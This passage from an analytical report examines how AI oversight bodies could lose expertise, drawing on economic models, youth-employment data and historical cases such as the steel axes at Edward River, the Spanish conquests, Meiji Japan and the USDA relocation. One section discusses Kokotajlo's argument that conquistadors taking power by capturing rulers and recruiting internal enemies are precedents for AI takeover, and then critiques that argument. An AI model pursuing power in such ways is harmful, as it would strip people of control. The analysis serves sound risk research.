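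If the elasticity is above 4, society can settle at either of two steady states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. It ends up with none if its knowledge starts below a tipping point, which rises as AI becomes more accurate. Past a critical level of accuracy, the high-knowledge state disappears and knowledge collapses from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge does not collapse in this way, but more accurate AI still reduces it and, beyond some level of accuracy, leaves people worse off.

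An elasticity of 4 means that a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third, which is a strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real elasticity, but they note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less sensitive to the reward. AI evaluators do not need a licence, so their field lacks that protection.

The danger also shrinks if AI can produce general knowledge itself. This is most plausible where a computer can check the result, as with formal mathematical proofs. In the example, an automatic inflow of 0.5, a tenth of the original human contribution, would hold X at 2 even if people contributed nothing. Such "synthetic data" prevents general knowledge from falling to zero, although better AI advice still lowers the stock. Much of AI oversight cannot be checked automatically, because deciding whether a risk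 is acceptable takes judgement.

Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a policy of deliberately making AI advice less precise. A regulator would block the advice until general knowledge had recovered, then cap its accuracy at the level that makes people best off in the long run. The policy works only if knowledge has not already fallen too far to recover without AI.

The regulator would also have little room for error. In very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/α of the level that causes collapse, where α describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. The trap exists only when α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80 per cent of that level. Overseers who applied the policy to their own tools would immediately miss more failures, because their monitors would be less accurate.

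### A sudden hiring freeze

*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modeling a sudden disruption. In its model, AI makes workers more productive from one period to the next, and firms respond immediately. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks. Seniors complete more tasks than juniors, and juniors become seniors by doing tasks. Firms do not hire extra juniors to secure their future supply of seniors, even when the seniors they train are more productive than those hired from outside.

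In one of the paper's simulations, AI makes seniors 73 per cent more productive and juniors only 2 per cent. Working through its equations for 100 tasks gives these numbers of workers:

| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 41.0 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 41.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 28.2 | 31.1 |
| Long run | 28.7 | 29.8 |

The existing seniors can suddenly do 99 of the 100 tasks, so junior hiring almost stops. By the next period, many seniors have left and hardly anyone has trained to replace them. The number of seniors falls 15 per cent below its long-run level. Firms then rush to hire juniors, and the swings gradually die down. People who start their careers during the freeze become what Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort".

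In this simulation, 41 per cent of seniors leave each period. If a tenth left each year, as in the invented agency described earlier, a period would last about five years, and the shortage of seniors would appear about that long after the freeze.

The outcome depends on whom AI helps and how. In a second simulation, AI raises juniors' productivity by 35 per cent and seniors' by about 4 per cent. The number of juniors falls from 42.6 to 30.0, then climbs smoothly to 36.4. If AI instead helps juniors learn faster, hiring does not fall until the faster learning has produced extra seniors. Very fast learning can produce a permanent cycle in which firms hire no juniors in one period and run short of seniors in the next.

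The model probably understates how much a shortage of senior workers would harm an overseer. In the model, enough juniors can always replace a senior, so firms still finish every task. But in oversight, extra beginners would not make up for an experienced evaluator's tacit skill.

However, the freeze happens because the amount of work is fixed. Friebel and colleagues show that if cheaper services attract enough new demand, a productivity shock causes a hiring boom first and a freeze later. If the first simulation had 200 tasks instead of 100, firms would need about 99 juniors in period 1. A jump in AI capabilities would give a testing institute more work, so it would have reason to freeze hiring only if its budget did not grow with its workload.

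### Would older experts keep knowledge alive?

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each generation consists of identical people who respond to the same private reward. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out older experts, whose main work may be preserving and passing on what they know. Robbins draws on anthropology, where some researchers attribute long human lives partly to the help grandmothers give younger relatives. Senior practitioners similarly teach, set standards and correct mistakes, and AI advice does not remove their reasons for doing so.

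The mathematics supports Robbins on the most extreme outcome, in which general knowledge falls to zero. A steady contribution from older experts enters the equation in the same way as synthetic data and prevents that outcome. In the numerical example, a group supplying a tenth of the original contribution would preserve two fifths of the original stock of knowledge.

However, that contribution is steady only if new people keep joining the group. Today's senior experts learned as juniors, so if fewer people learn deeply now, there will be fewer such experts in 30 years. Ide's model does have overlapping generations, and automation still slows learning in it because experts take on novices only when they need their labour. Robbins's objection therefore makes a complete collapse less likely, but a long decline remains possible unless institutions pay senior people to teach even when they don't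 need junior staff.

### Young workers' jobs in 2026

The clearest signs that firms are offering fewer of the jobs in which people learn come from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 and find no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

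The US Census Bureau's *You're (not) Hired* finds a similar pattern in different data. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. The main cause was a drop in hiring, as in the model of Friebel and colleagues.

AI may not be responsible for all of this. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) draw on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements and argue that it is too early to blame AI. The jobs most exposed to AI are often ones that people began doing from home after the pandemic. If remote work turned out to be the cause, juniors would still be missing out on training, but restricting AI would not restore their contact with senior colleagues. Ide cites a study in which young engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same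 place as senior colleagues.

The evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment is weaker in Europe. Catrinescu (2026) reports in *The Capability Transfer* that the number of young people working in information and communication technology in the euro area fell by 18.6 per cent in three years. But the European Central Bank attributes the weak youth job market there to the business cycle, and the OECD considers the role of language models limited. According to research that Friebel and colleagues cite, early-career employment has fallen in Denmark, but firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised tasks instead of cutting staff.

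Employers' hiring plans differ by sector and size. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of firms surveyed expect AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. However, 43 per cent of large firms in the information economy expect to hire fewer entry-level workers. Those firms train many of the people whom institutions that oversee AI would want to recruit.

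These figures count jobs, but Ide's mechanism concerns who trains the people in them. Ide acknowledges that the evidence does not yet show where displaced juniors go to work next, and mentions only anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms. Public agencies could benefit from such a shift, because AI companies would compete less for beginners. But the recruits would then depend on the agencies' own experts for training.

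### An assumed rate of decay

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies the idea of lost expertise directly to government, in a scenario set around 2049. Highly capable AI draws attention to dramatic crises, so institutions neglect slower problems, delegate more decisions to AI and lose the ability to challenge it. In the model, human decision-making capacity, C, changes each year according to

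C_next = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

where D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and U is 1 if people leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. With full delegation and disuse, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo's main scenario passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

Sahoo's sources do not support the 8 and 9 per cent rates well. The figure for disuse rests partly on "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which Sahoo cites as showing that complex skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month. That article is about short-term memory, not professional skill, and its title contradicts the claim. Sahoo then converts the monthly loss to 8 to 12 per cent a year, but it compounds to between 72 and 93 per cent. For losses when staff change roles, Sahoo cites a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

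Sahoo tests the model against US federal spending on prevention, which supposedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 per cent of the total. If $150 billion were 86 per cent of federal spending, the whole budget would be about $174 billion, but the US government spends trillions. Even if the figures were correct, spending would be a poor measure of the ability to challenge an AI system's decision.

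Sahoo varies the rates and finds that the point of no return moves to anywhere between 8 and 50 years but never disappears. This consistency is weak evidence for the model, because the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall. If an agency started with 100 experts, lost 17 per cent of them each year and trained ten new ones a year, it would level off at about 59. That would be a serious loss, but the agency could recover by training more people.

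### How quickly expertise could disappear

In most of these models, expertise erodes slowly. In Ide's example, the losses overtake the gains after nearly 30 years. Catrinescu models a firm in which AI gradually absorbs tacit knowledge. In that model, junior jobs reach their low point in 2027 and a shortage of senior staff begins in 2032, leaving 1.5 per cent of the firm's tasks uncovered by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. These dates depend on how fast AI absorbs tacit knowledge, which Catrinescu acknowledges nobody has measured.

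A sudden jump in AI capabilities could do damage much faster by making existing knowledge obsolete. Acemoglu and colleagues keep the rate of change, s, constant, but their equation also shows the effect of raising it. If a field began to change ten times as fast, as AI does late in Chan and colleagues' model of an intelligence explosion, s in the numerical example would rise from 0.1 to 1. The knowledge passed on would drop from 5 to 0.9 in a single step, with everyone working as hard as before. No amount of effort could keep it above 1, because new developments would overtake it before the next generation could use it. Overseers could reduce the loss by sharing findings every few weeks instead of once a generation. This loss would be a form of overload, since no expert would have left or forgotten anything. The models of apprenticeship and hiring do not include overload.

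The models suggest how a drop in private-sector training could affect a regulator, although none of them includes one with a fixed budget, legal powers and companies to supervise. An agency that recruits experienced people from industry might not notice a freeze in junior hiring at first. About five years later, if Friebel and colleagues' simulation is a fair guide, it would find fewer candidates and compete for them with the firms that had stopped training.

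## Historical cases of societies facing a sudden technology gap

The economic models describe how skills disappear, but they leave out authority, meaning who gives orders and why people follow them. Historians and anthropologists have studied societies in which a foreign technology upset lines of authority within a few years. One of the best-known cases involves steel axes in northern Australia.

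### Steel axes and the elders

Between 1933 and 1935 the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp spent 29 months among the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal groups on Cape York Peninsula. These groups still hunted and gathered on their own land, but steel axes were reaching them from an Anglican mission to the south. Sharp's essay "Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians" (1952) became a classic account of how a tool can change a society. Taylor (1984) sets out its argument in detail in *Of acts and axes*.

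Older men's control of axes began with trade. The stone came from quarries about 650 km to the south, through a chain of trading partners who exchanged it for barbed spears. This trade took place at large ceremonies and helped draw people to them. Only men made and owned axes, but everyone needed one. Women, children and young men had to borrow from an older male relative, and kinship decided whom they could ask. Each loan therefore confirmed the lender's authority over the borrower. A myth also linked the stone axe to one clan.

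The missionaries ignored all this. They sold steel axes in the mission store, paid workers with them and gave them to anyone they thought deserving, including women and children. Older men tended to distrust the missionaries and so missed out, and some had to borrow axes from younger relatives or women. Trading partnerships declined, and men had fewer reasons to attend the ceremonies. The elders knew as much as before, but they were bypassed because people could now get an axe without them.

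The missionaries also became "bosses" of a kind these groups had never had, able to direct whole groups regardless of age, sex or kinship. Previously, land stewards, marriage-makers and ritual leaders had each held authority only within a limited area, and most people could expect some authority during their lives.

Sharp thought that the belief system would collapse next. Myths tied each clan to a tract of land and to a set of animals, objects and activities, its "totems". No myth explained the steel axe. It might belong to the clan that owned the stone axe, or to the Ghost clan, which already had many European things. Many other imports raised the same problem. Sharp wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted that people would abandon their totemic beliefs, and that missionaries could then help them build a new culture.

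### Taylor's follow-up

In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor describes going to Edward River, a former mission settlement of about 280 people, to test the prediction in 1968. Most residents were not Yir Yoront, who had mainly moved to another settlement, but many came from other groups that Sharp had studied. Taylor argues that the prediction applied equally to them.

Taylor's observations cast doubt on Sharp's conclusion, although church records seemed to support it. By 1967 about 270 people had been baptised, and 25 of the 53 recognised couples had married in church. But attendance at services had fallen sharply by the time Taylor arrived, soon after the state government had taken over from the Church. Adults and children could name their totems without hesitation, and Taylor could match the sacred sites on his maps to Sharp's. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them.

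People had fitted the newcomers into their existing beliefs. In one new myth, God tried to teach the ancestors to read, but they found it too hard, so they gave back the books and guns and kept their spears. Another myth, about a burning hut, explained the origin of all human races in a few sentences. Most foreign goods needed no local myth, because people assumed Europeans had their own "stories" for them. When alcohol caused trouble, people told each other that they did not have its story and so did not yet know how to use it.

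Taylor traces Sharp's mistake partly to a single list of more than 220 totems, which Sharp had recorded for one clan of about 40 people. If all 26 clans had lists that long, together they would cover some 5,000 things and leave no room for anything new. Taylor could find no such lists 35 years later. He concluded that totems were labels for events in myths, which supported each clan's claim to its land, so an axe without a myth did not threaten the belief system. However, he did not collect a new list from the same clan, and he admits he cannot say whether people had forgotten many totems in the meantime, so the belief system that survived may have been incomplete.

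Some practices had disappeared. The last large initiation ceremony, which required many clans to cooperate, took place in 1946. People also stopped performing rituals to increase the supply of wild food once the settlement store provided most of what they ate. But they used dances from the initiations in a new ceremony that released a dead person's house for other occupants. People had previously abandoned such houses, but this became impractical once the government had built permanent ones.

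Elsewhere, elders gave up a central rite with little resistance. *The design plans of mythless rites* describes how a missionary at Port Keats, in Australia's Northern Territory, feared infection and blood loss and persuaded them in the 1940s to let him circumcise several boys. A mission hospital then took over, performing the operation on infants, and the traditional ceremony lapsed. Within a decade, young men's behaviour had noticeably changed.

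### Who ran the settlement

The people of Edward River kept much of their culture but did not govern themselves. Under a 1971 state law, a minister had to approve the local council's by-laws, and a state official chose two of its five members. A 1974 reform made future councils fully elected. Government staff ran the workforce and most services. Their department's stated policy was "to work itself out of a job", but in 1984 Taylor doubted that it would succeed.

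His explanation centres on kinship. Residents accepted orders from European bosses, but accepted them from one another only as far as kinship allowed. Aboriginal foremen and councillors therefore had formal powers that they could not comfortably use. The settlement's court had no jurisdiction over the breaches of Aboriginal custom that caused most disputes. Residents preserved their own rules about authority by leaving management to outsiders, but this also made the outsiders' role permanent.

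Other research puts more of the blame on government. Macdonald argues in *Colonizing Processes, the Reach of the State and Ontological Violence* that Aboriginal people rebuilt societies based on kinship and locality, and that "self-management" programmes later undermined them. Taylor cites a similar problem at Jigalong, in Western Australia, where missionaries left in 1969 and an all-Aboriginal council took formal control four years later. The councillors were caught between traditional law and the duties of the managers they had replaced, so the community had regained authority but still lacked an institution that could use it.

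The axes were only an indirect cause of this loss. Colonial law had put the land under state control before Sharp arrived. But demand for European goods also contributed, because Aboriginal people invited the Anglicans to found the Edward River mission in 1938 to secure a regular supply. In the mission's early years, Aboriginal residents built the houses and hunted for much of the food. Later, as rations, wages and imported materials arrived, the settlement came to depend on its staff. *The Revolution of the Ax* describes a comparable dependence on missionaries among South American forest peoples who wanted steel tools.

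An AI regulator could lose control in a similar way. It might keep its staff, traditions and legal name but rely on AI companies for testing tools, data and access to models. Its survival would not show that it could still refuse those companies anything. The comparison is imperfect, because legislatures can compel AI companies to cooperate, whereas the people of Edward River had no such power over the state of Queensland.

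### The capture of rulers in Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires were faster and far more violent. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall explains them mainly by epidemic disease, divisions among indigenous peoples and steel weapons. Seizing the local ruler was a standard Spanish tactic, and its effects differed greatly between the two empires.

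In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, while an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby. John Hemming's *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970) recounts how Atahualpa went on ruling from captivity. His chain of command still worked, but it now protected the invaders. His subjects collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and his generals held off from attacking. One general came to Cajamarca, where the Spaniards took him prisoner as well.

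In Mexico, Hernán Cortés took control of the Aztec ruler Moctezuma in 1519, although Restall has questioned whether Moctezuma was really a captive for much of that time. The tactic failed in 1520, when the capital rose against the Spaniards after they massacred people at a religious festival. Moctezuma lost his authority and died, and his brother Cuitláhuac took over the resistance. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. They had an accepted way of choosing a new ruler, so holding the old one did not paralyse them for long.

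The timing of the epidemics suggests how much disease can explain. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered the capital, so it does not explain his entry. But it killed Cuitláhuac within months and weakened the city before the final siege in 1521. In Peru, an epidemic may have arrived before the Spaniards. Atahualpa's father died in the 1520s, possibly of smallpox, and Atahualpa and his brother fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro arrived just as the war was ending and found allies among Atahualpa's enemies.

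Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final siege, alongside tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers. If the allies numbered 50,000, Spaniards made up less than 2 per cent of the force. Steel, disease and allies each made the others more effective, so nobody can neatly separate their contributions to the outcome. For example, smallpox killed rulers in allied towns, and Cortés could then influence who replaced them.

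Even these conquests were not immediately complete. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. In central Mexico, according to James Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992), local communities kept many of their own officials and written records for generations under Spanish rule. As at Edward River, some institutions survived the loss of sovereignty.

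### Conquest as an analogy for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, drew on these cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that small groups took over large regions with few resources, little initial knowledge of the places they invaded and only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. An AI system might therefore not need overwhelming superiority to take power. Other writers on AI risk cite the British colonisation of Australia, or how the East India Company changed from a trading firm into a government.

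The cases do support the narrower claim that a newcomer does not have to match a state's total strength if it can control the state's leaders or recruit its internal enemies. An AI system with harmful aims, or a person using AI, could try both.

But AI would lack some of the conquerors' advantages. No epidemic would automatically weaken its opponents. The Spaniards could live off the land and receive reinforcements by sea, while today's AI systems depend on data centres that people power, repair and can switch off. People can also test an AI system before using it, an option the Aztecs did not have with Cortés. On the other hand, AI can run as many copies, and it has learned from a vast body of human writing, while Cortés relied on interpreters.

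Conquistadors also arrived already wanting gold, land and power. Their success shows what determined people could do with an advantage, but it isn't evidence that AI systems would want power. Conquest is also unlike the milder failures in which an AI regulator keeps operating but can no longer check what companies tell it. Edward River is a closer parallel for those failures, because people there sought out the supplier they came to depend on.

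### How Japan gained time to rebuild

Japan faced a large gap in military technology and kept its independence. In July 1853 four American warships under Matthew Perry entered the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had no navy that could resist them. Under treaties signed over the next five years, it admitted foreign traders, gave up the right to try many foreigners in its own courts and lost control of its import duties.

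In 1868 reformers overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled for more than 250 years, and nominally restored power to the emperor. The new Meiji government abolished the semi-independent feudal domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and adopted a constitution in 1889. Japan regained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899 and full control of its import duties in 1911, 58 years after Perry's arrival.

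It had this time partly because the Western powers mainly wanted trade and ports for their ships and did not try to conquer the country. They were also busy elsewhere. Britain, France and Russia fought the Crimean War in the 1850s, Britain faced a rebellion in India and a war with China, and the United States fell into civil war in 1861.

Japan had also begun learning before the crisis. Marius Jansen's *The Making of Modern Japan* (2000) describes scholars who had studied Western medicine and science through Dutch books since the eighteenth century. Officials knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842. Japan had many literate administrators, including samurai who ran the domains. The Meiji government could therefore build on people and skills that the old system had produced.

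Japan then hired experts from abroad, and by the mid-1870s it employed about 500 foreign engineers, teachers and advisers on temporary contracts. They passed on their tacit knowledge by training Japanese successors. Japan also sent students overseas, and leading ministers spent almost two years travelling through America and Europe to study how other countries governed.

Having more time to respond was not enough by itself. China had 11 more years of warning than Japan, counting from its defeat in 1842, but its government reformed more slowly and faced the Taiping Rebellion, in which millions died. Japan's success shows that a country can keep governing itself by replacing the institutions that first faced the shock. The shogunate fell, and the samurai lost their stipends and special status.

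Japan's method would be harder to use against very fast AI progress. Steamships and artillery improved over years, so what students learned abroad was still useful when they returned. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, as in the later stages of Chan and colleagues' model, it would advance as much during a 21-month study tour as it would in more than 17 years at today's pace. The visitors would return knowing about systems that companies had long since replaced. Preparing before the shock and keeping teachers inside the agency would help more than occasional visits to leading AI companies.

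### Critical junctures and the Black Death

The contrast between Japan and China suggests that the same kind of shock can have very different results depending on a society's institutions. Economists and political scientists call such a shock a critical juncture. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) applies the idea to AI and takes its main example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*.

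The Black Death killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Labour became scarce, so wages rose. In Nagar and Eaves's account, this turned a small initial difference between institutions in Eastern and Western Europe into a large one. Lords in the East used their power to cap workers' pay, and serfdom grew stronger there. In the West, where lords did not cap pay, workers gained power and feudalism weakened.

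After the Black Death, rulers in western Europe tried to hold down wages. In 1349 England ordered workers to accept pre-plague pay, and in 1351 Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers. Employers competing for scarce workers often paid more anyway. Resentment of the labour laws contributed to the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. The outcome depended less on what the lords wanted than on what they could enforce. For AI oversight, a country's ability to enforce a law therefore matters at least as much as whether it has one.

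Eastern Europe also changed much more slowly than "shock" implies. Serfdom hardened over the centuries after the plague, as landowners gained political power and exported grain to the West. Historians still disagree about how much the plague contributed.

Nagar and Eaves expect AI to push institutions apart because it affects many sectors, moves faster than law, is unequally available, and divides governments over how to define it. One of their examples is already visible in how American social media platforms handle deepfakes. A 2024 study found that platforms removed sexual or otherwise unwanted deepfakes when people reported them as copyright violations, but not when people reported them as privacy violations. The United States had a specific law for the copyright complaints but not for the privacy complaints, so an older law determined how platforms responded to a new technology.

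Their general rule is that institutions will diverge more if AI capabilities grow quickly and stay concentrated in a few countries. If progress is slower and spreads widely, governments will have time to copy what works elsewhere. The rule is plausible, but it does not identify which existing differences will matter. Analysts usually find the decisive difference only after the outcome is known, so the theory is more useful for explaining the past than for warning a particular regulator.

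### Cases chosen for their outcome

Conquests become famous because they succeed, so an estimate of the odds of a takeover based only on Cortés and Pizarro would be much too high. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, a larger force than Pizarro's with the same kinds of weapons. Only four of them reached Mexico. In southern Chile, the Mapuche kept much of their territory free of Spanish control for centuries. Neither the peoples of Florida nor the Mapuche had an emperor for the invaders to capture.

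Adding the failures still leaves too many possible causes. The four main cases differ in almost everything that might matter:

| Society | Warning before the crisis | Role of disease | What outsiders mainly sought | Self-government 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec Empire, 1519 | Little | Large | Wealth and rule | Local only |
| Inca Empire, 1532 | Little | Possibly large, before the invasion | Wealth and rule | A small independent remnant |
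| Edward River, 1938 | Decades of contact | Not the cause of falling numbers, in Sharp's view | Conversion and settled life | Very limited |
| Japan, 1853 | At least a decade | Minor | Trade and ports | Yes, with limits on courts and tariffs |

Japan had more warning than the Aztecs, but it also suffered less from disease and faced outsiders with smaller ambitions. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences kept Japan independent. But Edward River shows that a sudden change in technology does not always destroy a culture, and Japan shows that a society on the weaker side of a technology gap can stay independent.

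Sharp's mistaken prediction is also useful because he stated it clearly enough for someone else to check, which Taylor notes few anthropologists have done. People who use these histories to forecast the effects of AI could do the same by naming an institution, the power they expect it to lose and a date.

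## What happens to organisations that lose their experts

The historical cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one cause. Researchers can learn more from natural experiments, in which an outside event removes experts from some organisations but not from similar ones, because the unaffected organisations indicate what would have happened otherwise. In the best-studied examples, politics or a business decision removed the experts, so these examples show what losing experts does to an organisation, but not that technology causes such losses.

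### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities. About a decade later, Allied bombers destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two shocks to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities.

Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980, measuring their output by their scientists' publications and citations. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how well a department was doing. Officials dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, so Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians while many other departments lost nobody. Bombs hit some buildings and missed others nearby. Waldinger could therefore compare badly affected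 departments with those that lost little or nothing.

Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with only 0.05 for losing 10 per cent of its facilities. The standard deviation here measures how much output varied between departments. If output followed a bell curve, an average department would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd after losing the scientists, or to the 48th after losing the facilities.

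The bombed departments recovered after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. By then, even a 25-year-old dismissed in 1933 would have been 72. Nearly all the dismissed scientists would have retired or died anyway, so their absence alone cannot explain the gap.

### Why the damage outlasted the scientists

Waldinger's explanation is that departments that lost good scientists then hired weaker ones. Losing stars did much more harm than losing other scientists, because stars attract other successful people.

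Hiring can preserve a loss of quality. Suppose the average quality of a department's scientists is 100, and dismissals lower it to 90. If new recruits are only as good as the remaining staff, the average stays at 90 even after the department fills every post. If recruits instead fall halfway between the current average and the original average, the gap shrinks from 10 to 5 once the whole staff has turned over, and to 2.5 after a second turnover. With 30-year careers, a department that lost its best scientists in 1933 would still be 2.5 points below its original average in 1993.

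Waldinger's earlier work on the same dismissals supports this account. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no sign that scientists became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department. But *Quality Matters* (2010) found that doctoral students had less successful careers if their department had lost eminent professors. The losses hurt doctoral students more than the colleagues who stayed, much as Ide's model of apprenticeship would predict.

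This mechanism could plausibly affect an AI testing institute. Such institutes recruit from a small pool of specialists who have other offers, and many of them want to work with people they can learn from. If its best evaluators left, an institute could fill every vacancy and still do its job less well than before. But it might recover faster than a German university, because AI specialists change jobs often. A professor appointed in 1935 could occupy a post until the 1960s, while an institute that regained its reputation could soon hire better people.

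The fourfold difference between people and facilities is less likely to carry over to AI oversight. The equipment most scientists needed in the 1930s was far less expensive than what scientists need today. To test a frontier model, an AI evaluator needs a great deal of computing power and access from the company that built it, so an institute that lost either could be unable to test models even if it had plenty of experts.

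The war in Ukraine may eventually provide a modern comparison. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10 per cent fewer papers. About 5 per cent of the most prolific were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22 per cent of top universities had suffered physical destruction. Because these losses happened together, their effects are hard to separate, and 17 months of war was too short a period to tell which would last.

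### Managers whom firms could not replace

German companies also forced out people of Jewish origin, often years before any law required it. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) traced the senior managers of 655 firms listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange. Managers of Jewish origin held almost 16 per cent of senior posts in 1932 and practically none by 1938.

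Firms tend to dismiss managers when business is bad, so a fall in share price after managers leave may not have been caused by their departure. Huber and colleagues therefore compared firms by their share of Jewish managers in 1932, before the Nazis took power. Share prices at firms with many Jewish managers moved in line with those at other firms until January 1933, then diverged. The average firm that had employed Jewish managers lost 22 per cent of its senior managers, and its share price fell by about 10 per cent relative to firms that had employed none. In July 1943 the difference was still about 11 per cent. Dividends and returns on assets fell too, so the decline did not only reflect investors' opinions.

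Nazi persecution could have hurt these firms in other ways. But the effect was still large among firms the regime favoured, and it hardly changed when Huber and colleagues accounted for whether the public regarded a firm as Jewish.

The firms hired replacements, but the new managers had less experience, fewer degrees and fewer seats on other companies' boards. Share prices fell only at firms where the Jewish managers had made up a large share of the university-educated managers or had held a large share of the connections to other firms. Firms that lost mainly experience did not see the same fall. This is some evidence against the view that long experience is the hardest thing for organisations to replace, although the study measured experience crudely, by whether someone had already been a senior manager in 1928.

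Connections may matter to AI overseers too. The head of a testing institute may know whom to call at an AI company when a test gives an alarming result, or which foreign institute has seen the same problem. A successor has to build those relationships again. The problem isn't limited to the person at the top, since German firms also lost value when senior managers below the chief executive left.

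The estimated effect was smaller among firms in cartels, which limited competition, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A government agency has no competitors and no share price, so the public might take years to notice that its leadership had weakened.

### Two US agencies that moved to Kansas City

A closer parallel to an AI regulator comes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In June 2019 it announced that most jobs at two of its research agencies would move from Washington to the Kansas City region. The agencies were the Economic Research Service (ERS), which studies farming, food and rural life, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which awards about $2 billion a year in grants. Staff had about four months to decide whether to move, and more than half of them left.

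GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) is the main official evaluation of the move. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. Its figures show that both agencies replaced the people they had lost, but not their experience:

| | ERS | NIFA |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent full-time staff, September 2018 | 273 | 288 |
| July 2020 | About 150 | About 150 |
| June 2022 | 285 | 323 |
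| Share of staff with two years' service or less, September 2018 | 16% | 18% |
| September 2021 | 66% | 79% |

By September 2021 each agency had 246 permanent full-time staff. The number with more than two years' service had fallen from about 229 to 84 at ERS, and from about 236 to 52 at NIFA. NIFA had 15 per cent fewer staff than before the move, but 78 per cent fewer experienced staff.

Output fell sharply at first. ERS's research reports and journal articles dropped by half between the 2018 and 2020 fiscal years, according to Government Executive (2023). At NIFA, the median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. Seven of the agency's eight budget staff left, and the grants it pays out by formula ran about two months late in 2020. But GAO judged that productivity at both agencies had largely recovered by the end of September 2021, two years after the move. By then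 NIFA was processing competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years.

The law requires ERS to publish short-term outlook reports on farm commodities, so it gave these priority, and their number held steady while longer research suffered. A depleted AI regulator would probably also meet its legal deadlines and postpone exploratory work, such as designing tests for abilities that no model yet has. Outsiders who checked only whether it was doing its legal duties would miss the decline.

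Losing managers made recovery harder. In a year, the number of managers and supervisors fell from 32 to 27 at ERS and from 38 to 28 at NIFA. Officials told GAO that too few managers remained to help make hiring decisions. An AI agency that lacks a permanent leader, as CAISSI did in November, could face similar hiring delays.

The two-year recovery seems to contradict Waldinger's finding that such losses last for decades. The difference may come partly from what the researchers measured. GAO counted reports and days, which don't measure whether the new economists' work was as good as their predecessors'. ERS reports also take up to two years to complete, so departed staff may have begun some of those published in 2021. In late 2022, USDA's deputy secretary, Jewel Bronaugh, still spoke of the institutional knowledge that disappears when so many people leave (Federal News Network, *USDA has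 recovered from attrition, but new research staff is less diverse*).

The supply of replacements also matters. ERS employed 131 economists in September 2019 and 168 two years later, slightly more than before the move. The agencies were allowed to hire for critical jobs without the usual competitive ranking, and officials said letting people work from anywhere helped them recruit. Between August 2021 and May 2022, NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs. An AI regulator could copy these methods, but they would work less well if qualified people were scarce everywhere.

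USDA's leaders had reason to expect the departures. Their briefing papers estimated that 65 to 75 per cent of ERS staff would quit if the agency left the Washington area. Yet the department assumed that no one would quit when it forecast that the move would save taxpayers more than $300 million over 15 years, a forecast GAO had examined in an earlier evaluation. USDA officials had also asked the agencies in 2017 not to write detailed long-term workforce plans. An ordinary management decision can therefore deprive an agency of most of its experience in a few months.

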